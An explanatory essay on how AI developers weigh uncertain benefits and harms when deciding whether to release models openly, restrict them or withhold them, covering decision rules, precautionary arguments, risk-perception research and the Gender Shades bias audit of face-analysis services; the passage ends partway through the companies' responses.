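# How AI developers weigh benefits and harms they cannot fully foresee

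## What developers have to decide and what they cannot know

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to decide what to build, what to release and what to keep back before anyone can list the uses, good or bad, that others will find for them. Technology policy researchers encountered the same problem earlier with nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. It is harder with the AI models of the 2020s because one model serves so many purposes and some ways of releasing it cannot be undone.

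A team that has trained a working general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, can release it fully, release it in a limited way, or withhold it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish seven levels of access in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, customers use it through an app or send it requests from their own software, while the model stays on the company's machines. Towards the open end, the company publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make the model behave as it does, and anyone can then download, run and alter it. Developers call this open weights. A company can also limit a release to vetted organisations (restricted access), or start with weaker versions and smaller audiences (staged release).

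General-purpose models are dual use, meaning that the same capability serves both beneficial and harmful ends, so developers can rarely choose only the good uses. A model that writes working code also helps people write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. Developers can only partly remove the dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added afterwards. Removing this material may also weaken useful abilities.

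Withholding the model also prevents some beneficial uses. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list several uses of openly released models: analysing sensitive records that must stay on the premises, making versions for languages that large companies neglect, and security work by defenders who can run the model on their own machines. Z.AI, a Chinese company and one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes such models and so has an interest in the case for releasing them. Even so, the benefits are real enough that a developer needs a reason to refuse release.

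### Three kinds of not knowing

Teams tend to call the effects of a model uncertain and leave it there. The word covers three conditions that call for different responses.

When the odds are known, a team can list the possible outcomes and put a well-founded probability on each. Prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, comes close to this. Developers report the share of attacks that succeed within ten attempts against a given model. That share was falling for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, though it remained fairly high. Even this figure measures only how often attacks succeed in testing. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", because results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, so AI developers know the odds less often than published percentages suggest.

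A team may instead know what could happen but have no reliable estimate of how likely it is. In 2025 several developers tested whether their new models could help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The companies could not rule this out from the tests, and released the models with additional safeguards. They had no reliable estimate of how likely it was that a novice would make such a weapon with a model's help, partly because it is hard to tell to what extent the difficulty of getting materials still stops people who have the instructions.

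Unawareness means not having thought of a possibility at all. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) give an example in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*. Developers built general sentiment classifiers, programs that judge whether a text is favourable or unfavourable, to assess product reviews. Other people later used such classifiers to predict suicidal intent. A team listing the hazards of a tool for sorting shop reviews would be unlikely to consider that it might miss a warning in a suicidal person's message, or that it might catch one and help save a life. A list of foreseen uses can therefore leave out benefits as well as harms.

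General-purpose models make this uncertainty normal. *Predictive policing*, software that forecasts where or by whom crimes will occur, had a bounded task, and researchers could build up evidence about it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that a new application of a general model requires only a prompt, and that the range of applications has no limit.

Developers also find it easier to learn from a mistaken release than from a mistaken decision to withhold a model. An unforeseen harm from a released model leaves victims, complaints and sometimes a lawsuit, but an unforeseen benefit from a withheld model leaves no evidence, since nobody knows what they would have done with it. A developer that learns only from visible mistakes will therefore rarely find out when it has been too cautious.

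A possibility that one person overlooks may occur to another, so developers can do something to reduce their unawareness. Boyarskaya and colleagues use two terms from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke to describe how people fail to foresee things. A failure of nerve is being unable to conceive that something new is possible, while a failure of imagination is having too thin a picture of the future in which it arrives. They judge failures of nerve less of a worry in AI, where researchers readily believe that almost any problem has an AI solution. To look for failures of imagination, they read 35 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that began requiring statements on the possible bad effects of research in 2020. Some researchers interpreted benefits as benefits to companies or governments, and harms as obstacles to deployment. Others left misuse for engineers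 and users to worry about, or treated theoretical work as exempt. One team wrote that a failure of its method "will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". The 35 papers were those already public before a deadline, and the study reports themes without counts, so it shows that these blind spots occurred but not how common they were.

The authors overlooked many harms that people whom a system ranks or rates, but who never use it, might have named at once. Boyarskaya and colleagues therefore want developers to consult these people, along with specialists in the field of use. They also point out that, even after consultation, developers must choose between permitting only the uses on an approved list and forbidding only the uses on a blocked list. An approved list guards against harms nobody has thought of, but it may not serve everyone who needs the tool. A blocked list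 leaves room for unforeseen benefits but also lets unforeseen harms through.

A team should still look for possible harms even though it cannot foresee them all. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, complains in CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm* that people usually use "we can't anticipate everything" as a reason to anticipate nothing. He proposes searching archives of past AI failures for similar products, changing one assumption about the business, such as having a social network rely on subscriptions instead of attention, and asking prospective users to write scenarios of both good and bad outcomes. These exercises help a team think of more possible effects, but they cannot measure how much it has still missed. Only records of what later happened can show how well people anticipate effects.

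### Collingridge's dilemma

Releasing a model, watching its effects and then correcting it often fails, for reasons that David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, explained in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In the early stages, when people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Once people can see the harm, control "has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes and reassesses the book.

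His example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but changing the car meant changing much else that had developed around it. The obstacle is partly technical, because one developed technology depends on many others, and partly political, because, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, "constituencies that have accreted around the technology" want it to continue.

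Collingridge thought people could manage the dilemma by giving up on early prediction and preferring decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. But flexibility costs money, and the philosopher Marvin Croy objected in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) that a developer who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy argued that total ignorance would give no reason to favour the correctable path over any other, and that when a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, the less flexible path may be better. He thought that with most technologies, developers have some early knowledge of the effects, though less than they will have later. An electric car in 1990 was new, but people could forecast its effects far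 better than those of the car in 1908. He concluded that developers should keep at least some correctable options among those they pursue. This rule is more usable than Collingridge's, and it suits AI teams because they usually know something about a new model from its predecessors.

Software updates weaken the second half of the dilemma. A company that runs a model on its own machines can observe use, block an account and send a fix to every user at once. Carmakers could not do this with the cars of 1908. But an update does not remove the businesses and habits that have formed around the model. In hospitals or power grids, serious damage may also occur before anyone recognises the fault. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) raises this point about AI under continuous deployment.

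Publishing a model's weights makes harms harder to correct, because nobody can recall the copies. A fix reaches only those who choose to install it, and deleting a dangerous model from a hosting site stops casual users more than determined ones. The developer also learns less about the model's effects because it loses sight of what people do with it, although outside researchers who can inspect the weights make up some of the loss. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A developer that starts closed, however, forgoes whatever good the open model would have done in the meantime.

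### Optimism and pessimism

When colleagues disagree over a release, one side soon calls the other naive or alarmist. Silicon Flatirons' *Technology Optimism and Pessimism* (2020) reports that several participants at a University of Colorado conference on the subject rejected the labels "optimist" and "pessimist" and preferred to call themselves realists or pragmatists. Their discomfort makes sense because the labels conflate three things.

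Optimism can be a forecast that good outcomes are more likely than bad ones. Evidence can count for or against that forecast, and a person may be optimistic about one thing and pessimistic about another. Berin Szoka, one of the speakers, said he was optimistic about technology and pessimistic about people.

Optimism or pessimism can also distort a forecast. Collingridge thought the experts whom large organisations commission tend to be unduly optimistic, and Boyarskaya and colleagues found researchers who wrote their statements of possible harm as sales pitches. Szoka, by contrast, blamed cognitive biases for people's habit of remembering only the bad effects of technology. The remedy in either case is a better procedure, such as asking someone with no stake in the launch.

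People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about a release because they have different attitudes to risk. Two directors might both give a release a 90% chance of doing great good and a 10% chance of doing serious harm, yet one votes for it and the other against. Neither has made a forecasting error, and further tests that confirm the odds will not resolve their disagreement. Bengio and colleagues allow for this when they write that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for less capable models, depending on the decision-maker's risk tolerance. Some formal decision rules express this attitude as a number that sets how much weight an option's best outcome gets relative to its worst.

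Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, distinguishes optimism from pessimism in the title of an essay, *Innovating Like an Optimist, Preparing Like a Pessimist*. She describes herself as an optimist who thinks it important to think like a pessimist. She builds because she is optimistic, and uses pessimism to search for problems, which she likens to a lawyer's training in spotting issues. A developer can do the same without expecting a worse outcome. Fiesler believes that many harms are unintentional because people didn't foresee them, and in University of Colorado Boulder's *Intervention! How Ethical Speculation Could Prevent Future Tech Trouble* she calls the consequences of leaving them until after launch "ethical debt".

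Fiesler has turned the search for possible harms into a classroom exercise in which students invent an episode of the science-fiction series *Black Mirror* about a current technology, then consider how to prevent what they imagined. *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination* (Klassen and Fiesler, 2022) draws on interviews with twelve instructors about how such exercises went. The instructors were mostly enthusiastic, but the interviews did not test whether the students' fears came true. None of the specific stories the instructors recounted involved race, and most said they had few students from racial minorities, which suggests that what a group foresees depends on who belongs to it. The exercise also gives students practice in imagining and preventing harms, but not in imagining benefits nobody had planned.

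### Four kinds of review

Organisations try to make these habits of thought routine through reviews. Four kinds matter here, and the best way to tell them apart is by the question reviewers ask in each.

| Review | The question |
|---|---|
| Adverse-effect review | Who could the system harm through its use, failure or misuse? |
| Safety review | Can the system cause serious harm, and are its safeguards adequate? |
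| Ethics review | Should the work go ahead, and on what conditions, in the judgement of people outside the project? |
| Bias review | Does the system work worse for some groups of people, or treat them less fairly? |

In practice, organisations combine these approaches and use other names for them. Many call an adverse-effect review an impact assessment. The NeurIPS statements were short impact assessments in which researchers reviewed their own work. Companies include safety reviews in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which twelve companies published or updated in 2025. Tse and colleagues instead divide the work into six stages, from identifying risks to governing them.

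The reviews also deal with different kinds of ignorance. A bias review measures error rates, so it comes closest to working with known odds. A safety review mostly tests for dangers that someone has already named. An adverse-effect review is meant to identify new ones, so unawareness limits it most. Only the ethics review has an obvious place for benefits, because deciding whether work should go ahead requires asking what good it would do. A team that runs only the other three will learn more about possible harms but nothing new about possible benefits.

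## Rules for choosing when the outcomes cannot all be listed

A developer that has listed a model's possible effects still has to decide what to do. Economists and philosophers have worked out several rules for this, which can lead to different decisions even when nobody disputes the facts.

For example, a hypothetical company has trained a model that is unusually good at writing code. It can publish the weights (full release), let only vetted organisations use the model (restricted release), or withhold it. The company expects one of three cases: nearly all use will be benign, some people will misuse the model moderately, or some will misuse it severely. The first three columns of numbers show the net good in each case, in arbitrary units, with withholding at zero. The other columns show the figures the company needs for three of the rules.

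| | Benign use | Moderate misuse | Severe misuse | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 20 | −200 | −200 | 200 | 73 |
| Restricted release | 60 | 30 | −40 | −40 | 40 | 50.5 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

### Choosing from a complete list

A very cautious company might choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule economists call maximin. Here the company withholds, because 0 is better than −40 or −200. It would do the same if benign use were worth a million and severe misuse were extremely unlikely, because neither changes the worst outcome of any option.

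Another rule, minimax regret, treats a missed benefit as a loss. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. If use is benign, full release is best, and the regret is 40 for restriction and 100 for withholding. If misuse is moderate, restriction is best, and the regret is 10 for full release and 30 for withholding. If misuse is severe, withholding is best, and the regret is 200 for full release and 40 for restriction. The company picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is restriction.

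A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the company would reject can change its choice among the others. Suppose the company considers a defensive product that would gain 90 if severe misuse occurs and lose 50 otherwise. Its largest regret is 150, so the company rejects it. But adding it raises the best available payoff under severe misuse from 0 to 90. This raises the largest regret for restriction to 130 and leaves that for withholding at 100, so the company now withholds, even though the payoffs of the original three options are unchanged.

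In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize, proposed a rule for cases in which the evidence is too thin to support any probabilities. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains the rule and its origin. The company chooses an optimism index, a number *a* between 0 and 1. It gives the weight *a* to an option's best outcome and the remaining weight, 1 − *a*, to its worst:

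- Full release scores 100*a* − 200(1 − *a*).
- Restricted release scores 60*a* − 40(1 − *a*).
- Withholding scores 0.

The company withholds the model if its index is below 0.4, restricts it between 0.4 and 0.8, and releases it fully above 0.8. With an index of 0, the rule is the same as maximin. The index quantifies the difference between two directors who agree on every fact but vote differently, though no test of the model could show which director's index is right.

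The payoffs for moderate misuse have no effect on these scores. Hurwicz had a reason for leaving such middle outcomes out. He proved that anyone who accepts four modest-looking conditions must ignore everything between an option's best and worst outcomes:

- Preferences are consistent, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- An option that does at least as well in every case is at least as good overall.
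- It does not matter which case has which payoff.
- Splitting one case into two with the same payoffs changes nothing.

Two other options show why. The first yields 100 in one case and −200 in two, and the second yields 100 in two cases and −200 in one. Someone who accepts the conditions can rearrange the cases and merge each option's identical pair, which leaves both options with one good case and one bad, so they are equally good. Full release, with 20 in the middle, is at least as good as the first option and no better than the second, so it must be equally good too. The same would be true if its middle payoff were 99 or −199.

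Most people would rather have two good cases and one bad than one good and two bad. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* shows that this preference contradicts the other conditions, and its author finds the focus on the best and worst cases too restrictive. A reader's comment beneath the essay gives a likely reason for the problem, which is that someone who refuses to assign any probabilities has no principled way to weight the middle cases.

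A company willing to assign probabilities can calculate each option's expected value by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. Suppose it puts benign use at 80%, moderate misuse at 15% and severe misuse at 5%. Full release has an expected value of 80 + 3 − 10 = 73, restriction has 48 + 4.5 − 2 = 50.5, and withholding has 0, so the company releases fully. If moderate misuse stays at 15%, restriction becomes the better choice only when the probability of severe misuse exceeds about 16%. The gap between 5% and 16% is comfortable if the 5% comes from good data, but much less so if it is a guess.

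A company with only a rough idea of the odds can work with a set of probabilities instead of making up a single figure. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2014) reviews a rule for doing this, proposed by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. For each option, the company finds the lowest expected value that any probability in the set would give, then picks the option with the highest such value. If severe misuse could be anywhere from 2% to 25% likely, and moderate misuse stays at 15%, the lowest expected values are 13 for full release, 30.5 for restriction and 0 for withholding, so the company chooses restriction. This seems a sensible way to treat the chemical and biological risks of recent models.

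### A harm or benefit missing from the list

These calculations assume that the three cases cover everything that could happen. A company cannot fix an incomplete list by giving the missing possibilities a probability of zero, because anyone who assigns a probability to an event has already thought of it. Svetlova and van Elst report that Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved a related result in 1998 about standard models built on a full list of possible states. Under a few plausible conditions, a person in such a model is either aware of everything or knows nothing, so the model cannot represent someone who knows some things and is unaware of others.

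The economist Mark Machina suggested that the best someone who expects the unexpected can do is add a column headed "none of the above", though he warned that it would have "a very ill-defined consequence". *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012) quotes him alongside an older objection by G. L. S. Shackle that, because probabilities must add up to one, anyone who adds a sixth possibility to a list of five has to lower the probabilities of the first five.

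Economists who study growing awareness call their rule for that adjustment "reverse" Bayesianism. Under this rule, the possibilities already on the list keep the same odds relative to one another (Schipper, 2022, *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*). If the company reserves 10% for the new column, its 80%, 15% and 5% become 72%, 13.5% and 4.5%.

Suppose the new column holds a harm with probability *q*, valued at −500 under full release and −50 under restriction. The expected value of full release becomes 73(1 − *q*) − 500*q*, and that of restriction becomes 50.5(1 − *q*) − 50*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Above that, restriction has the higher expected value. Withholding is the best option only if *q* is more than about 50%, because restriction already removes most of the damage. A small chance of a harm the company cannot name can therefore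 be a good reason to restrict a model, but withholding it on that ground requires a much higher probability.

An unlisted benefit can offset an unlisted harm. If the company gives the unlisted harm a probability of 6%, restriction has the higher expected value, about 44 to 39. If it also gives a 2% probability to a benefit nobody has thought of, worth 500 under full release and 50 under restriction, full release again has the higher expected value, about 47 to 44.

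The company cannot tell from the original list whether that 2% should be 0.2% or 10%, or whether the benefit would be worth 500 or 5. Each side in a dispute over a release can therefore get the answer it wants by imagining a large enough harm or benefit. Full release would keep its lead if unknown harms and benefits were equally likely and equally large, but assuming so is as much a guess as the figures it replaces. To do better, the company needs evidence from outside the list, such as what happened after it released similar models, or how much damage one user could do before anyone noticed.

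Rules that don't use probabilities do worse here. If the table includes the unlisted harm, a company using Hurwicz's rule needs an index above about 0.92, instead of 0.8, to release fully, however unlikely the harm is. A company using minimax regret that adds only the unlisted benefit switches from restriction to full release, however unlikely the benefit is. A single far-fetched entry can decide the choice because these rules require no probabilities, which is also why they seem to suit ignorance.

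A developer can at least estimate how often surprises occur. The models that Schipper studies come from biology, where researchers want to know how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. Suppose a company has recorded the main effect of each of its *T* earlier releases, and *K* of these were of a kind it had not seen before. The probability that the next effect will also be new is then

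(*αK* + *θ*) / (*T* + *θ*)

where *θ* reflects how strongly the company expected novelty at the outset, and *α*, which is at least 0 and less than 1, how far past surprises make it expect more. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan used the simplest version, with *α* = 0 and *θ* = 1, in the nineteenth century. After 20 releases it gives 1/21, which happens to equal the threshold in the example. If *α* is 0.5 and eight of the 20 effects were new, the answer is 5/21, or about 24%.

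Neither figure is very reliable on its own. The formula assumes that each release is a similar draw from the same source, but a new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier one could. The formula also gives only the chance of something new, not whether it will be good or bad, or how large. Still, a company that has often been surprised is less justified in treating its current list as complete.

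### Keeping options open

Another rule for an incomplete list is to choose the option that leaves the most room to change course. David Kreps formalized this idea in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). In his model, a person first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. A person who prefers flexibility regards a menu as at least as good as any part of it, and may regard two menus combined as better than either alone. In the example, a company that publishes the weights has only one item on its later menu, while a company that restricts access can later release the model fully, keep access restricted, or withdraw the model.

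Kreps added a second condition: if adding some items to a menu does not improve it, adding them to a larger menu that includes the first does not help either. He proved that anyone who satisfies both conditions chooses as if she had a private list of future situations and valued each menu by adding up the value of its best item in each situation. The menu with only full release is worth 73. The menu with all three options is worth 80 + 4.5 + 0 = 84.5, because the company could pick full release after benign use, restriction after moderate misuse and withdrawal after severe misuse.

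In 1992 Kreps reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies. Someone who cannot say what might go wrong may still prefer to keep her options open, and an observer can infer from her choices which situations she is implicitly allowing for. However, many different lists of situations could explain the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this by letting people choose between menus of lotteries, which gave the observer enough information to identify a single list. They also allowed for people who prefer a shorter menu. A company might prefer fewer options if it expects commercial pressure to push it into a bad decision later, so it might promise in advance not to publish its model's weights.

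Kreps's theorem describes how a person who values flexibility chooses, but a company cannot use it to work out how much flexibility is worth. Croy made a similar complaint about Collingridge's advice to prefer correctable technologies. To put a value on flexibility, the company has to assume something about what it will learn while it waits. Adding a second period to the example shows this.

Suppose the same payoffs arise in two periods, under the same circumstances. Full release is permanent, so it yields 73 in each period, or 146 in total, while restriction in both periods yields 101. Now suppose that a period of restricted use reveals whether the public would use the model benignly, misuse it moderately or misuse it severely, and that the company then picks the best option for the second period. It gets 50.5 in the first period and 84.5 in the second, or 135 in total, which cuts the lead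 of full release from 45 to 11. Restricting first is worth more the longer the model will matter, and with a third period it comes out slightly ahead, at 219.5 against 219.

Flexibility also makes the company more sensitive to harms it has not listed. If restricted use would also reveal the unlisted harm from the previous section, the company does better to restrict first once the probability of that harm exceeds about 1.1%, instead of 4.8%.

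The argument fails if restricted use does not reveal what public use would be like, because the company would enter the second period knowing no more than before. Its best choice would then be full release at 73, for a total of 123.5, and it would have given up 22.5 without learning anything useful. This is a real danger because companies vet users to exclude those most likely to misuse the model. A year without incidents among hospitals and banks is weak evidence about what criminals would do. It is better evidence about faults any user would run into, or about uses the company had not expected.

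The argument also depends on full release being permanent. A company that runs the model on its own machines and can withdraw it could release it to everyone, learn from what happens and then choose the best option, for a total of 157.5, which is higher than if it started with a restricted release. So the case for starting with a restricted release is strongest when the company plans to publish the weights, or when the first serious harm would be irreversible.

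### The precautionary principle and its critics

Expected value treats a unit of harm and a unit of benefit alike. Supporters of the precautionary principle think that serious possible harms deserve special treatment. The principle has many versions. A strong one, applied to the company's model, has four premises:

1. Releasing the model could cause serious harm.
2. The company cannot show that the harm will not happen.
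3. When an action could cause serious harm, those who want to take it must first show that it is safe.
4. Withholding the model avoids the harm without causing any harm of comparable seriousness.

The company should therefore withhold the model until it can show that release is safe.

Almost any dual-use model satisfies the premise that release could cause serious harm, because the premise requires only that such harm be possible. The company can also never fully prove that the model is safe, since no test covers harms that nobody has thought of. The argument therefore depends mostly on who should carry the burden of proof and whether withholding the model is itself safe.

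The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued, most fully in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), that holding back can also harm people. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market spares some patients its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. If the precautionary principle forbids every option that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe, it forbids acting, not acting and every compromise between them. Sunstein argued that people find the principle usable only because they notice the dangers of one option and overlook those of the others.

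A company makes the same mistake if it doesn't question the bottom row of the payoff table, where the zeros for withholding are an assumption. Suppose that in the severe case criminals obtain a similar tool elsewhere, and that programmers with access to the company's model could have repaired some of the flaws the criminals exploit. The payoff for withholding might then be −50. Even a company that follows maximin would now restrict access instead of withholding the model, because its worst outcome under restriction is −40. Kevin Kelly argues more generally on his blog The Technium that inaction has unintended effects too, and that in a fast-changing environment the drawbacks of the status quo may become visible only over time.

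Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that it should apply only to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein himself accepts a version confined to catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), borrowed conditions from John Rawls for when it is reasonable to compare options only by their worst outcomes. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can guarantee, and face alternatives with outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any imagined disaster could justify precaution.

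These conditions answer much of Sunstein's objection, because few options threaten catastrophe and so the principle no longer rules out all of them at once. Under these conditions, the company in the example has no strong precautionary case for withholding, because it has rough probabilities and the benefits it would give up, between 30 and 100 in the milder cases, matter to the people who would receive them. A model that might help someone start a pandemic comes closer to meeting the conditions. Even then, they do not fully answer the objection, because the same model might help stop a pandemic, and deaths caused by withholding it would be as irreversible as deaths caused by releasing it.

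People's views on how much proof to require also depend on whether they stand to gain. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) discusses fossil fuels, where companies profit from production but do not bear the full burden of contamination. People who profit from acting early tend to favour fixing problems as they arise, while people who fear for their water want answers before production starts. AI developers are usually in the same position as the fuel companies, which is a reason not to let them alone decide how much proof is required.

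Max More, a philosopher who champions human enhancement, proposed the proactionary principle as a rival, drafting it in 2004 and revising it in 2005. An early wording on the website of the Extropy Institute, which promoted his ideas, set out what people proposing restrictions must do, which put the burden of justification on them. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) is more even-handed, though it still gives a high priority to the freedom to innovate. It gives responsibilities to anyone considering whether to "develop, deploy, or restrict new technologies". They should count the losses from restrictions and missed opportunities as fully as direct effects, and favour measures in proportion to the probability and size of the impact.

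More's principle is closer to expected value than its name suggests. As quoted in Econlib (2007), it gives irreversible or persistent impacts priority over transient ones. A developer could use that priority to justify restricting a model, particularly when the alternative is to publish the weights. Econlib also credits the principle with recognizing opportunity cost, the value of whatever one gives up by choosing something else. By that reasoning, progress that people never see because someone blocked a change is as much a cost as the losses they do see. Econlib's evidence is that people who look back to the year 1000 can see how lucky they are that earlier generations allowed drastic change. This is fair, but people survived those changes and could learn from them, so they are poor evidence about a technology that could do damage on a much larger scale.

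The proactionary principle is weakest at handling harms that nobody has listed. Max More, who proposed it, wanted people to give more certain threats priority over less certain ones and to weigh measures by the probability of their effects. Nobody can state the probability of a harm that nobody has described, so a developer following him would tend to leave such harms out. A strict follower of the precautionary principle leaves out unlisted benefits instead. To avoid both mistakes, a developer needs to reserve some probability for unlisted harms and some for unlisted benefits, and say openly how it arrived at the figures.

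### How enthusiasm distorts estimates of risk

Max More wanted decisions "based on science rather than collective emotional reactions", by which he meant public fear. Enthusiasm for a technology is also an emotional reaction, and psychologists have found that it affects estimates of risk. Those estimates matter for every rule that uses probabilities. In the example, a company should restrict release if it thinks the chance of severe misuse is 20%, but release fully if it thinks the chance is 10%.

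Riskier activities and technologies are probably somewhat more beneficial on average, because people do not put up with dangerous things that are useless. Yet Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit*, found that people tend to judge the ones they consider high in risk to be low in benefit, and vice versa. This pattern was related to a person's overall evaluation of the activity. For example, someone who likes nuclear power tends to think it is both useful and safe.

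This left open whether liking a technology changes how people judge its risks, or whether people had worked out a net balance and reported it on both scales. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this in two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They proposed that people base both judgements on a general good or bad feeling, a shortcut they named the affect heuristic.

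In the first experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and air travel. About half the students had roughly five seconds for each rating, which left little time for analysis. If a general feeling about an item drives both ratings, time pressure should strengthen the link between them, and it modestly did. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. When the researchers instead compared different students' ratings of the same item, the link was stronger under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items.

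The second experiment is more relevant to a company preparing a launch. The researchers asked 219 students in Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. The students then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. Depending on the group, the texts argued that the risk was high, the risk was low, the benefit was high, or the benefit was low. Each text discussed only risk or only benefit, so a careful reader had little reason to change the other rating.

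Many students who read about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology changed their ratings of both. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, they lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. Only about half of the texts moved the rating they were meant to move. When they did, the other rating shifted in the predicted direction 45% of the time, in the opposite direction 23% of the time, and not at all in the rest.

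A much larger replication, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022), supports most of this. It repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read that a technology was highly beneficial lowered their rating of its risk by an average of 0.62 points, although the text gave them no information about risk. Those who read that the risk was high lowered their rating of the benefit by 1.01 points, and those who read that it was low raised their rating of the benefit by 0.74. But reading that the benefit was low did not make people think the risk was higher. In the original 2000 experiment, the only two texts with results that went against the prediction were also about low benefits.

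Efendic and colleagues caution that neither study shows that feelings are the cause. People might reason that a technology with large benefits would not be in wide use unless it were reasonably safe. The participants were students and online volunteers rating familiar technologies, and AI engineers judging their own model may behave differently. But the practical risk for a developer is much the same whatever the cause. If a launch meeting opens with a demonstration of the model's medical uses, everyone may lower their estimate of the risk of misuse before anyone has discussed it, and if it opens with a frightening misuse case, they may lower their estimate of the benefits.

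Davies and Roy-Stang apply this research to AI in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025). They expect developers to concentrate on the harms that come to mind most easily, often because of a vivid news story, and to set safety goals too narrow to cover the rest. They base this prediction on general psychology and did not test it on AI teams. As a remedy that takes little effort, they propose that an organisation require a team to write down many possible risks before choosing which to work on. The experiments suggest that the team should also list many possible benefits, and that different people should estimate the benefits and the risks without seeing each other's figures until both sets are complete.

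## Bias reviews of commercial face analysis

A team that likes its own product may underrate the risks, but people outside the company can measure some of its faults. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that guess from a photo whether a face is male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold these services to software developers to build into their own products. Buyers had little information about how accurate the services were. None of the companies reported accuracy on the existing public test sets in its documentation. Microsoft warned that its service "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

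### Measuring each group separately

The public test sets would not have helped buyers much. In IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures, about 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations were near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

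They ran the portraits through the three services in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of faces that each service misclassified.

| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Face++ best illustrates why the researchers split the results by skin type and gender together. It misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women but fewer than one in a hundred darker-skinned men. Taken alone, its 16.5% error rate for all darker faces would suggest that it had trouble with dark skin in general.

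An overall accuracy figure can hide such a failure because it depends on who is in the test set. Suppose someone tests Face++ on 1,000 photos with the same mix of people as IJB-A, and the error rate for each group stays the same. The service would misclassify about 15 of the 44 darker-skinned women, or roughly one in three, and about 18 of the other 956 people. With only 33 errors in all, the company could truthfully advertise an accuracy of nearly 97%.

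Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the gaps, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in lighting and pose. They analysed the South African portraits alone, which were consistent and included both lighter and darker faces. The pattern was the same, and every error Microsoft's service made on these portraits was on a darker-skinned woman. The researchers could not tell whether skin colour itself was the cause, because it may go together with face shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the companies' training data.

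### How the companies responded

The researchers sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017 and published it in February 2018, naming the companies. IBM released a new version of its face analysis system 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after about six months.

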